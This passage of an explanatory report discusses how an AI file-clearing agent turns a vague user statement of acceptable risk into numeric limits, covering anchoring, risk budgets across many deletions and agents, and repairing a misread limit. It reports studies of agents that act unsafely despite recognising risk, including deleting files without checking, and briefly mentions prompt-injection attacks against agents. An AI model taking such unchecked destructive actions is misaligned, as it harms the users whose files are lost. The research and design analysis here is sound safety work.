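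In that proposal, whoever sets the test supplies the number, whereas the file-clearing agent has to supply its own. If the user confirms or changes the agent's number, the agent can base later decisions on a limit the user has seen, and a tester can check the agent's behaviour against it. The agent should record whether the user replied, since a confirmed 5% and an unanswered 5% would otherwise look identical in a stored profile.

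## How a chosen number pulls later estimates towards it

Once an agent has written "5%" in its notes, the number can affect its later work in two ways. The agent can apply it as a rule, for example by deleting every file that it rates below 5%. This is ordinary instruction-following, and a bad rule can be fixed by changing it. The number can also shift estimates that shouldn't depend on it, which is called anchoring.

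Suppose the agent chooses its 5% limit first and then estimates how likely the user is to need each file. The amount of risk the user accepts doesn't affect whether they will need a survey draft. But having chosen 5%, the agent may rate one file at 3.8% when it would otherwise have rated it at 3%, and another at 9.2% instead of 12%. Both estimates have moved 40% of the way towards 5%.

### When a shifted estimate changes the outcome

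If anchoring pulls an estimate only part of the way towards the 5% limit, the estimate stays on the same side of the limit. So as long as the limit stays at 5%, this kind of anchoring doesn't by itself change which files the agent deletes. It does harm when somebody uses the estimates for anything else.

In the folder of 40 files, the 25 safest had a 0.5% chance each and the 9 doubtful ones 3%. A 40% pull raises these estimates to 2.3% and 3.8%. The agent still clears the same 34 files, but it now tells the user there is about a 61% chance of needing at least one of them, compared with 33% under the unshifted estimates. If the user replies "stricter" and the agent applies a 1% limit to its stored estimates, it restores all 34 files instead of only the 9 doubtful ones. If the user loosens the limit to 10%, the agent deletes the file it rated at 9.2%, which it should have kept.

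Anchoring also bunches the estimates around the 5% limit, where a small random error can change the decision on a file. If every estimate's distance from the limit shrinks to 60% of what it was while the random errors stay the same size, the effect on decisions is the same as if the errors had grown by two-thirds.

### Why a precise number may pull harder

In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) later used these figures as a benchmark for language models. Researchers often summarise such results with an anchoring index, the difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between the two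 anchors. Here the anchors are 10 and 65, so the index is 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

The basic effect is one of the more dependable findings in psychology. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018) notes that one of the first large projects to repeat experiments across many laboratories reproduced it.

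In *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, Janiszewski and Uy (2008) found that people move less far from a precise anchor than from a round one. They propose that people adjust in mental steps, and take smaller steps when the starting number is precise. Someone starting from 5% might adjust in whole points, so three steps up would take them to 8%. Someone starting from 4.8% might adjust in tenths of a point, so three steps up would take them only to 5.1%.

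The evidence for this is thinner than for anchoring in general. The paper reports five studies, and the first had only 43 students. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat any of them. That attempt supported the effect of precision but not an interaction that the original study reported.

If the effect is real, false precision makes anchoring worse. An agent that records "4.8%" when it means "about 5%" adds no information about the user, and readers will probably adjust the number less. This prediction is about people, and none of the model experiments described below compared precise anchors with round ones.

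### How strongly numbers pull language models

These experiments used factual questions, business scenarios and grading tasks, so they are evidence about similar behaviour and not about risk statements.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then gave its own figure. The other 40 followed an irrelevant statement like "The slot machine stopped on 114." The researchers repeated each question up to 100 times per condition and counted it as anchored if the change in answers was statistically significant and large enough, which for the higher-or-lower questions meant an index above 0.4.

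By that standard, the share of questions that were anchored ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode to 61% for a tiny Qwen model. For GPT-4o, 37% of the higher-or-lower questions counted as anchored, but only 13% of those with an irrelevant number did. Both measures ignore direction, so a question could count even if answers moved away from the anchor.

Valencia-Clavijo looked at the probability that each of six small open models, the oldest of them GPT-2, assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. With anchors of 10 and 65 and new questions about the United Nations, the median difference in the expected answer was 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. Higher anchors usually raised the answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

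*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions, each with nine numerical options. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that contained either an anchor number or a string of Xs. In all four models, the anchor moved the expected answer towards it, by between 2% and 20% of the range of options.

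Owusu and colleagues then traced which connections inside the models produced the effect. Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of the most important connections. A fix for one kind of anchor might therefore work for the other, though the researchers didn't test any. The connections carried over less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so a developer would have to check any fix again after further training.

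More recent models may be less susceptible. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) reported only small average effects of random numbers on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But GPT-6.1 Sol could recall too many of the answers in a preliminary check for Jhang to treat its result as a formal test, since a model that can recall the answer doesn't need to rely on an anchor. A model can't recall whether a user will need a particular file next month, so strong results on factual questions may not carry over to such predictions.

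The measured strength of anchoring depends on the set-up as much as on the model. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran one anchoring experiment in 2,430 versions: nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro uses this range to show how easily a researcher could select a preferred result, and some of the extremes may be noise, since each version used a single model and a single question. Even so, a developer can't assume that an index from any of these papers describes their own agent.

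A tester can measure this pull directly by giving the agent the same files with a limit of 1% in view, then 10%, then none, each time in a new session, and comparing the estimates. If the average estimate is 4% with the 1% limit and 6% with the 10% limit, the index is the difference between the averages divided by the difference between the limits, which is 2/9, or about 0.22.

### Which countermeasures worked

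Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two older models. The table gives the share of questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Telling the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supplying background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Giving it another turn to refine its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Further training on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
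| Having it set a standard before it answers | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last remedy made a large difference, and only for Llama. For Qwen, it reduced anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions but increased anchoring on those with irrelevant numbers.

Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps, because reasoning models had the lowest rates in their main comparison, but later evidence doesn't support relying on it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models in October, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on business scenarios with numbered answer options. Anchors moved the answers of all seven models, by an average of 16% of the scale's length, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect. But the models seldom reasoned for very long, and only five scenarios tested anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number before answering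 reduced the effect in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction wasn't quite statistically significant (*p* = .057).

Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one. This lowered the index for Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised it for gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. A developer who adopted the method because it worked on one model could make another model worse.

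In the experiment closest to an agent reading its own notes, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*). In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades in this condition. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

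Only part of that drop is anchoring in the strict sense. On one text, GPT-4.1 marked the work down by nearly the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, as if any failing score were a bad sign. On another text, its grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, which is a pull towards the number itself. A warning to disregard the metadata removed that pull but left the overall drop unchanged. Asking for step-by-step analysis made the drop larger.

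The warning worked better when Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort marketing messages into three compliance categories. A stored wrong label cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there. They advise leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt where the workflow allows it, since neither instruction worked everywhere.

### When the number is the model's own

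In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the anchor, whereas the agent chose the 5% itself. That could make the number more influential, because it comes with the agent's own reasons, or less influential, because the agent has a record of having guessed.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether a model's first number pulls its later estimates towards it, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank.

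Some of that difference is harmless consistency, because a model that can't see its first answer may give a different one by chance. The experiment also concerned a choice between two options, so it doesn't show that a limit the model has chosen will shift its estimates of something else. There appears to be no published test of that.

Research on people gives no reason to expect a warning to solve the problem. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two replications of work on anchors that people generate themselves. One found evidence that forewarning does not change how far people adjust from such anchors. The other tested forewarning and two other factors, and found that none of them changed the size of anchoring effects.

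### Keeping the estimate apart from the threshold

It is safest for the agent to estimate each file's risk before the threshold appears in its context. The part of the system that makes the estimates receives the files and their history, but not the threshold, the user's risk statement or earlier decisions. It saves its estimates, so if the user changes the threshold, ordinary code can compare the saved estimates with the new value without rerunning the model.

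In a long job, the estimates need a fresh session even if the steps are in the right order, because the 5% from the first folder is already in the conversation by the second. A fresh session can still contain other anchors. An example in the prompt such as "3 of 100 files" could pull estimates towards 3%, and the rating of one file could influence the next. A developer can check for these effects by changing the example and shuffling the files.

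Some steps do need to see the limit, such as the one that writes the message to the user. They should get it together with the words it came from:

> The user said "a small risk of losing something is fine". The agent took this to mean a limit of about 5% per file, which the user has not confirmed. Limits from 1% to 10% are also plausible.

With this note, an assistant working on a later step can reread the request and check whether the decision holds across the range, which a bare "risk limit: 0.05" doesn't allow. The range may also act as an anchor, and nobody seems to have tested whether it pulls later estimates less than a single number does. But the note at least stops the assistant from mistaking a guess for the user's instruction.

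The agent should round any number that people or models will read to the precision the evidence supports. The code that compares estimates with the limit can keep the decimals, since anchoring doesn't affect it and early rounding could move a file's estimate across the limit.

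## Setting one limit for many actions

An agent can estimate every risk perfectly and still do far more damage than the user expected by applying a modest risk limit to many actions. Suppose the user has a 5% chance of needing each of 40 files, and the agent accepts that risk and deletes them all. If the chances are independent, the probability that the user needs none of the files is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of losing at least one needed file is about 87%. On average, the user loses two needed files, and the chance of losing three or more is about one in three.

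At 1% per file, the chance of at least one loss is still about 33%. If the user meant 5% for the whole job, an even split allows only 0.125% per deletion, one-fortieth of the limit the agent used.

The 87% figure is high because it assumes every file is right at the limit. In the folder from the earlier sections, most of the deleted files were far below 5%, and the chance of at least one loss was about a third. If the user meant 5% for the whole job, that is still more than six times the risk they accepted. Repeating the job raises the risk further. An agent that keeps the total risk of each weekly clear-out to exactly 5% has about a 93% chance of losing something over a year.

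### When losses come together

Expected losses always add up, so the average is two lost files (40 × 0.05 = 2) whether or not the losses are independent. But the chance of losing at least one file depends on how the losses are related. If all 40 files belong to a cancelled project that has a 5% chance of starting again, the user will need either all of them or none, and the chance of any loss is only 5%. With four such projects of ten files each, restarting independently, the chance is about 19%, and files are lost in groups of ten.

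Links between files can also push the chance above 87%. Suppose the user will certainly need exactly two of the 40 files, and the agent can't tell which. Each file then has a 5% chance of being needed, and deleting all 40 will certainly remove both of the needed files.

A misread limit also links the agent's decisions, because it pushes them all in the same direction. Random mistakes in the agent's estimates partly cancel over many files, though not completely, because the agent tends to delete files whose risk it underestimates and keep those whose risk it overestimates. The errors from a limit that is too loose don't cancel. For the earlier user, a lost file does 99 units of harm, where one unit is the benefit of clearing a useless file. Deleting a file with a 3% chance of being needed therefore does this user 2 units of net harm on average. After nine such deletions, there is a 76% chance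 that no needed file has been lost and the 5% limit looks fine. After 900, the expected net harm is 1,800 units, and luck will typically move the total by only about 500 either way.

### Giving the whole job a budget

Engineers who plan routes for robots and aircraft often set a limit on the probability of failure and look for the best plan within it, an approach called chance-constrained planning. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, point out that the operator of an underwater vehicle wants to limit the chance of losing it during a mission, not at each moment. They divide the mission's limit among its steps by using a standard inequality:

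P(at least one failure) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*.

The sum counts an outcome with two failures twice, so it can overstate the chance of failure but never understate it. If the file-clearing agent keeps the sum of its risks at or below 5%, the chance of losing anything is at most 5%, however the files are linked. This makes the sum a practical risk budget, and planners still use it, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

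Adding up the risks can lead to more caution than necessary, and *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) works out how much. If no two failures can happen together, the sum is exact. If failures are independent, a 5% budget split evenly over 40 deletions gives a true risk of about 4.9%. The sum is badly wrong only when failures always coincide, which makes the true risk 0.125%.

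The split doesn't have to be even. Ono and Williams compare the problem to a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of crashing during a race. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so the driver should take most of the risk at the corner. Their algorithm starts with equal shares and plans the best route those shares allow. It then takes some of the unused risk from steps that didn't need their full share, divides it among the steps that did, and plans again. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ayton and Levine, 2016) explains that taking away unused risk leaves the current plan valid, so a new round can't produce a worse one.

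Ono and Williams tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the sea floor with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. An older method, which spread the risk evenly and used a more cautious bound, kept the vehicle 99 metres up on average, with almost no chance of a crash. The new method lowered the average to 55 metres, with a 3.7% chance of a crash. A third method, which estimated the risk from only 20 simulated runs, reached 51 metres but had an 8.5% chance of a crash, which shows that an overall limit can be broken when the individual risks are poorly estimated.

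*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares the two ways to split a budget more directly. With a 3% limit, an even split left the true risk far below 3%, while moving risk between steps brought it close to the limit.

### An uneven split for the files

An agent can't delete part of a file the way a vehicle can move a little closer to the sea floor, so it has to choose which files to delete within the risk limit. Suppose the user has accepted a 5% risk for the whole job. The 25 safest files in the folder are one-gigabyte installers, each with a 0.5% chance of being needed, and one of the files with a 3% chance is a 20-gigabyte video.

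| Plan | Risk used | Space freed |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, 0.125% per file | 0% | nothing |
| Ten installers | 10 × 0.5% = 5% | 10 GB |
| The video and four installers | 3% + 4 × 0.5% = 5% | 24 GB |

The even split frees no space because even an installer's risk exceeds its share. The last plan frees the most space, but it shows a weakness of this kind of budget, which limits the chance of a loss but not its size. The user can download an installer again but may have no other copy of the video. Irreplaceable files need a separate, much smaller budget.

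After the last plan, 21 installers remain and the agent has no risk budget left. It should keep them and tell the user that deleting them would free 21 gigabytes but add up to 10.5 percentage points to the risk.

The assistant shouldn't restore the budget just because nothing has gone wrong so far. If the budget returns to 5% after every harmless deletion, it becomes a 5% limit per file, and the user may not find out for months whether a deletion was harmless.

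Averaging the risks has a similar flaw. *DreamGuard* (2026), a safety check for agents, scores the immediate hazard of an action separately from the risk building up over the task, and smooths the second score with a moving average. That may work if each new score already reflects the earlier actions. But if an agent averaged its own estimates for each file, the average would still be 5% after 40 deletions with a 5% risk each, and the agent would never stop.

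Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built a system that gives an AI agent one risk budget for all its steps. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes, gives the worst ones the most weight, and compares the result with the remaining budget. If the step would go over, the system rejects it and has the agent try something else. After a few failed attempts, it ends the task with a safe standard reply. If a step uses exactly what is left, the agent takes it and then stops.

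The average success rate of attacks that inserted malicious instructions into the prompt fell from 77% to 45% across four models. For GPT-5.2, removing the budget raised the rate from 48% to 81%. That comparison shows that some limit helps, but not that a shared limit is better than one for each step, because the version without the budget had neither. The budget was also measured in points from a risk-scoring system, and the experiment tested attacks, not users' statements about risk. Ending the task makes sense during an attack, but if deleting the video would exceed a file-clearing agent's limit, the agent should move on to the installers.

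### Limits too strict for any work

The opposite mistake is to hold every step to a limit that the user meant for the whole job. In the folder, a limit of 0.125% per file would stop the agent from deleting anything. Under the *b*/(*b* + *L*) rule, that limit implies that losing one file is 799 times as bad as clearing a useless one is good. Pan and colleagues likewise found that smaller budgets blocked more harmless steps.

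The problem gets worse if harmless steps, such as listing a folder or reading a date, also count toward the risk budget. Splitting 5% evenly over 1,000 steps leaves 0.005% for each, which is far too small for the agent to estimate. If the agent rounds every tiny chance up to 1% to be safe, five harmless steps use up the whole budget.

Developers can avoid much of this by counting toward the limit only the steps that could cause the harm it covers. They can also estimate risk for groups of files, since a model's guess of 0.5% for one installer may be little more than false precision. If records show that users wanted 5 of 1,000 old installers again, they support an estimate of 0.5% for the group.

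### One risk at a time or all together

A user who would accept a 5% risk on one file may have no reason to object to a high total risk across many files. If deleting an unneeded file gains 1 unit and deleting a needed one does 19 units of harm, then deleting a file with a 3% chance of being needed gains 0.4 units on average. Forty such deletions gain 16 units on average, even though there is a 70% chance of losing at least one needed file. For this user, the 5% limit should apply to each file, because a 5% limit on the whole job would rule out 39 of the 40 worthwhile deletions.

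In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused a single toss but was willing to take 100. Samuelson proved that these choices are inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the bets could lead to. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson gives a version of the proof in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that starts from the last toss. The colleague would refuse the 100th toss whatever had happened before. The 99th is then the last toss he might take, so he would refuse that one too, and so on back to the first.

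By similar reasoning in reverse, a user who would accept the next deletion no matter how many files they had already lost should accept all 40. But this assumes that their attitude stays the same throughout, and Samuelson warns in a footnote that his result may fail if it doesn't. Someone might not mind losing one file but find losing five a disaster, because they would have to rebuild a project. That person can consistently accept one deletion and refuse 40.

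Stefánsson also questions the proof's principle that if you would prefer not to add a bet however the earlier bets turn out, you should prefer not to add it to the package. Someone who cares about the overall spread of results can reject this principle. A package of 100 tosses wins $5,000 on average and has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall, far lower than the chance of losing money on a single toss.

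Repeating the bet made Samuelson's colleague less likely to lose money overall because wins could offset losses. But for a user who cares about each file, freeing a gigabyte doesn't make up for losing a contract. Samuelson adds that insurers make each owner safer by dividing risks among more people, not by taking on more risks. An agent that deletes 40 files instead of one adds risks, and the same user bears them all.

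Whether people look at the total is partly a matter of habit. In *Choice Bracketing* (1999), Read, Loewenstein and Rabin distinguish judging many choices together (broad bracketing) from judging each in isolation (narrow bracketing). They conclude that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices because it takes all the consequences into account, but argue that narrow bracketing works better in some situations. In experiments on investing, sharing and shopping, *Revealing choice bracketing* (2024) found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of people and broad bracketing 13%.

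A user who says "a small risk is fine" may therefore be thinking of one file and not have considered the total. They may also struggle to work it out. In *Investment decisions and time horizon*, business students made systematic mistakes when estimating the results of playing a gamble 5 or 50 times. That is a good reason for the agent to state the total as well as the limit per file.

The developer has to consider a different total, the losses across all users. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) that it can matter whether designers look at a risky decision from the individual's point of view or at the combined effect of many such decisions. If 100,000 users each run one clear-out with a 5% risk, each will probably lose nothing, but the developer can expect about 5,000 to lose something. People's own attitudes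 don't settle which view to take. In the abstract for a Global Priorities Institute seminar, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma notes that people tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't determine which attitude should change.

### What tests of long tasks have found

Recent experiments measure how agents fail over several steps, but none of those described here gave an agent a vague risk statement and tracked the statement's effect over many actions.

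*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) used an automated attacker to pressure an agent in 180 scenarios, first for up to four turns and then for up to ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every turn carried the same independent risk, the four-turn figure would imply about 76% after ten. The much smaller rise suggests that the agent fails early in some scenarios and rarely in others, although some runs also ended before reaching the limit. The rate rose more steeply, from 62.9% to 80.0%, in a category called long-horizon instability. Multiplying a single-step failure rate over a long task can therefore give a badly wrong answer, so a tester should measure whole tasks.

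However, success on whole tasks can hide risky steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training agents over many turns didn't consistently improve their individual actions, but helped more after an error and late in a long task. An agent that finishes more tasks because it recovers from its mistakes may be no safer when it permanently deletes something.

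A budget also fails if the agent doesn't notice that a step is risky, because it will count that step's risk as zero. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine older models on 328 simulated situations. In one, an agent had deleted files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. The models recognised more than 98% of such actions as risky when the actions were described in general terms, but when they had to act, they behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. Those safety rates would be higher in ordinary work, because the situations came from runs in which agents had already done something dangerous. Adding a separate check, in which the same model reviewed a general description of each proposed action, raised GPT-4o's rate from 9% to 72%. That is a reason to have a separate check estimate each step's risk,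 rather than the agent proposing the step.

The agent may also lose track of the budget during a long job. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a set of 120 scripted tests of memory failures in long tasks, does not establish whether keeping track of constraints would reduce those failures. If ordinary code stores the remaining budget, the agent doesn't have to rely on the model's memory for it.

### How a limit changes scope between agents

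When several agents share a job, the scope of a limit can change while the number stays the same. Suppose a planning agent has to clear a drive of 160 files and assumes the user accepts a 5% risk for the whole job. It gives four other agents a folder of 40 files each, with the note "up to 5% is acceptable". The table shows the total risk if the agents use the full limit and the risks are independent.

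| What the agents take the 5% to cover | Even share per file | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole drive | 0.03% | 5% |
| One folder | 0.125% | 19% |
| One file | 5% | nearly 100% |

In the last case, the user can expect to lose eight files. Every agent has followed the note, and anyone who checked the logs would find 5% at every stage.

The planner described by Ono and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by attaching each limit to named parts of the plan. In their example, passengers in a small automated aircraft accept a 1% chance of missing their planned stops, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. A note between file-clearing agents could be just as specific:

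> The user said "a small risk of losing something is fine". The planning agent took this to mean up to a 5% chance, across all four folders, of losing any file the user needs in the next year. The user has not confirmed this. Your folder's share of the 5% is 1%.

The planning agent has given each folder 1% and kept the last 1% in reserve. An agent that needs only 0.4% can return the rest for use in another folder, much as Ono and Williams's algorithm moves unused risk to the steps that need it.

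A single program should keep the running total of risk. If two agents both see that 1% is left and act at the same moment, they can each use it and together exceed the limit. The program can prevent this by reserving the risk for one agent before that agent deletes anything and refusing the other's request.

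## Correcting a reading after work has been built on it

Suppose the user reads the agent's message about the 40 files and replies, "I meant much less risk than that." The agent answers that it will use a stricter limit from now on. This corrects the reading in the conversation, but the 5% may already be in several places that a new message doesn't change.

### Where the old number survives

The clean-up script still contains `p_needed < 0.05`, and if it runs every Sunday, it will use the 5% cutoff again next Sunday. A rule that clears anything unopened for 365 days may come from the same reading. The agent may also have added a second folder to its plan because most of the files there fell below 5%.

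By the time the reading is corrected, the 34 files are already out of the folder. A summary or stored profile may say that the user "accepts a 5% risk", and a later session about family photographs may load it. Another agent that received the note "up to 5% is acceptable" never receives the correction.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in programming. After a user corrects an assumption, the plan, the choice of files and the half-written code still reflect the old one, so with every later instruction the model is patching work that has the wrong structure. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Users Change Their Minds* that conclusions can also outlast the instruction behind them. If the agent deletes "5% limit" from its notes but keeps "second folder: safe to clear", it will still treat that folder according to the old limit.

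### How well models drop a corrected reading

A model can acknowledge a correction and still produce an answer shaped by its first reading, even in a short conversation with no scripts or profiles. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, September 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help polishing a memo "for tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed launch, the assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the text still reads like a pitch to executives.

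Lin and colleagues at Meta ran about 7,160 trials on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly using 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each task included an ambiguous request and a message clarifying it. None of the tasks concerned acceptable risk, so the results are evidence about a similar behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each answer succeeded and scored its "contamination", meaning traces of a reading the user had ruled out.

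Both models succeeded more often when the clarification came first than when the ambiguous request did. Pro succeeded in 50.0% of trials compared with 42.8%, and Flash in 55.4% compared with 45.7%.

Models did worst at coding when the ambiguous request came first, succeeding in 24.4% of coding tasks compared with 69.3% of writing tasks. The coding tasks may have been harder, but contamination was also about twice as high in coding, at 0.256 compared with 0.125. Lin and colleagues suggest that early assumptions become part of a program's interfaces and data formats, where a local edit doesn't remove them. In coding, models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases and acted on it in 86.4%. Clearing files with a script, as an agent might, is closer to coding than to writing.

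The researchers also compared several ways of carrying the conversation forward:

| Method | Success | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Summary | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| Record of a single current state | 44.6% | 0.295 |

In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries made an open question look settled. Only 5% adopted the wrong reading, so the usual fault was failing to mention that the question was still open.

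More traces of the old reading didn't always mean less success, and summaries improved success while leaving more traces. A memo can still be useful with a few phrases left over from the wrong audience, but a script that still contains the old limit will delete the wrong files.

### Rebuilding instead of patching

Lin and colleagues then told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. If each rate came from 40 runs, successes rose from 7 to 11, a difference that chance could easily produce.

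They also varied what the model did before the ambiguity was settled. When it answered at once, it committed to a wrong reading in 40% of runs, and contamination averaged 1.20. When it listed its assumptions before answering, these figures fell to 27.3% and 0.82. When it asked first, it never committed to a wrong reading, but contamination still averaged 0.40. Contamination fell to zero only under a two-phase policy, in which the model settled the ambiguity and then wrote a new answer from the clarified request.

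The intervention tests used only about 200 trials in total. A model did the judging, and both tested models came from one developer and have since been replaced by newer ones. Lin and colleagues present the tests as checks on their explanation, not as a general fix.

An agent can go further than rebuilding in the same conversation by opening a new session that contains the user's request and correction but not the old plan or summary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends restarting from the current specification once corrections no longer change how the model interprets the task.

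### Whether the order alone explains it

Models also do worse in multi-turn conversations where nobody corrects anything. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Giving the details of a task one at a time lowered average performance by 39% compared with giving them all at once. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

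Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details themselves and then rely too heavily on those answers. That fits the account by Lin and colleagues. But models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, which could hurt performance even if they had dropped their earlier readings.

If a model simply gives more weight to recent messages, that should help a correction, because the correction comes last. This preference therefore doesn't explain traces of the old reading, though it could explain lower success if the model gives too little weight to details of the original request. After twenty more messages in a long job, however, the correction is in the middle of the conversation, where models are more likely to miss it.

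Lin and colleagues don't rule out recency, position in the prompt or general trouble following instructions as explanations. Their rebuilding test can't rule them out either, because an instruction to start again adds emphasis as well as removing old assumptions.

Conversation length is a less likely explanation. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the average score was 0.778 when the whole task came in one message, 0.734 in a long conversation where nothing changed, and 0.469 with revisions. Agents also failed in ways other than keeping an old requirement. They often left out a requirement that the user had withdrawn, and sometimes they put a new value in the wrong place.

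Newer models still have the problem, but a single correction may not reduce their accuracy much. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) found that revising two details lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy from 99% to 97% on maths problems and from 80% to 77% on database queries, but raised it from 86% to 90% on software engineering tasks. When the user also revealed details gradually and switched tasks, accuracy on the maths problems fell to 80.5%. Zhang and colleagues used conversations with more revisions. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of their tasks when it received the final request directly, and 18.4% after the conversations with the most changes.

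Restating the request helps, but it doesn't fully undo the effect of the old context. In tests by Laban and colleagues, a final message repeating everything raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% for a single complete instruction. Tack and colleagues restated the exact current request at every turn. After task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, short of the 80% it reached from one message.

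### Finding the reading that was wrong

If the user writes "I meant much less risk than that", the agent can tell that the number is probably the problem. If the user had written "that's not what I wanted", the agent wouldn't know whether it had misread the number, the scope, the period or the kind of harm. Even the clearer complaint leaves some doubt, because a user who meant 5% for the whole job would also object to too much risk if the agent had allowed 5% for each part.

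*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) presents a method for checking an assistant's earlier interpretations. For each thing the user might have meant, the method identifies which of those interpretations would be wrong. An interpretation's score is the total probability of the possible meanings it excludes.

Suppose the agent read the statement as a 5% risk per file, but now believes there is a 50% chance that the user meant 1% per file, a 30% chance of 5% for the whole job, and a 20% chance of 1% for the whole job. There is then a 70% chance that it got the number wrong and a 50% chance that it got the scope wrong. These add up to more than 100% because both can be wrong at once. The agent should check the number first, but it shouldn't assume that the scope was right.

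The method keeps an interpretation with a low score, asks the user about one with a middling score and removes one with a high score. Morosini and colleagues tested it in free-form guessing games played by Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed 8.1 more interactions on average to find the answer, compared with 41.8 if it started over. In simulated booking conversations, where the user could easily repeat the details, the gap was much smaller, at 2.6 against 3.2. Recovery also took 41% less effort with the method than with asking the same model to find its own mistake.

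These results seem to conflict with the advice to rebuild, but the agent can act on both. It should keep the file histories and anything else that doesn't depend on the old reading, and rebuild everything that does.

The method assumes that the user wanted the same thing all along. If a user was content with 5% until they lost a file, they changed their mind, and the earlier interpretation was not wrong. The files need the same repair either way, but a developer who counts this change of mind as a misreading will draw the wrong conclusion about the default.

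### Repairing the clear-out

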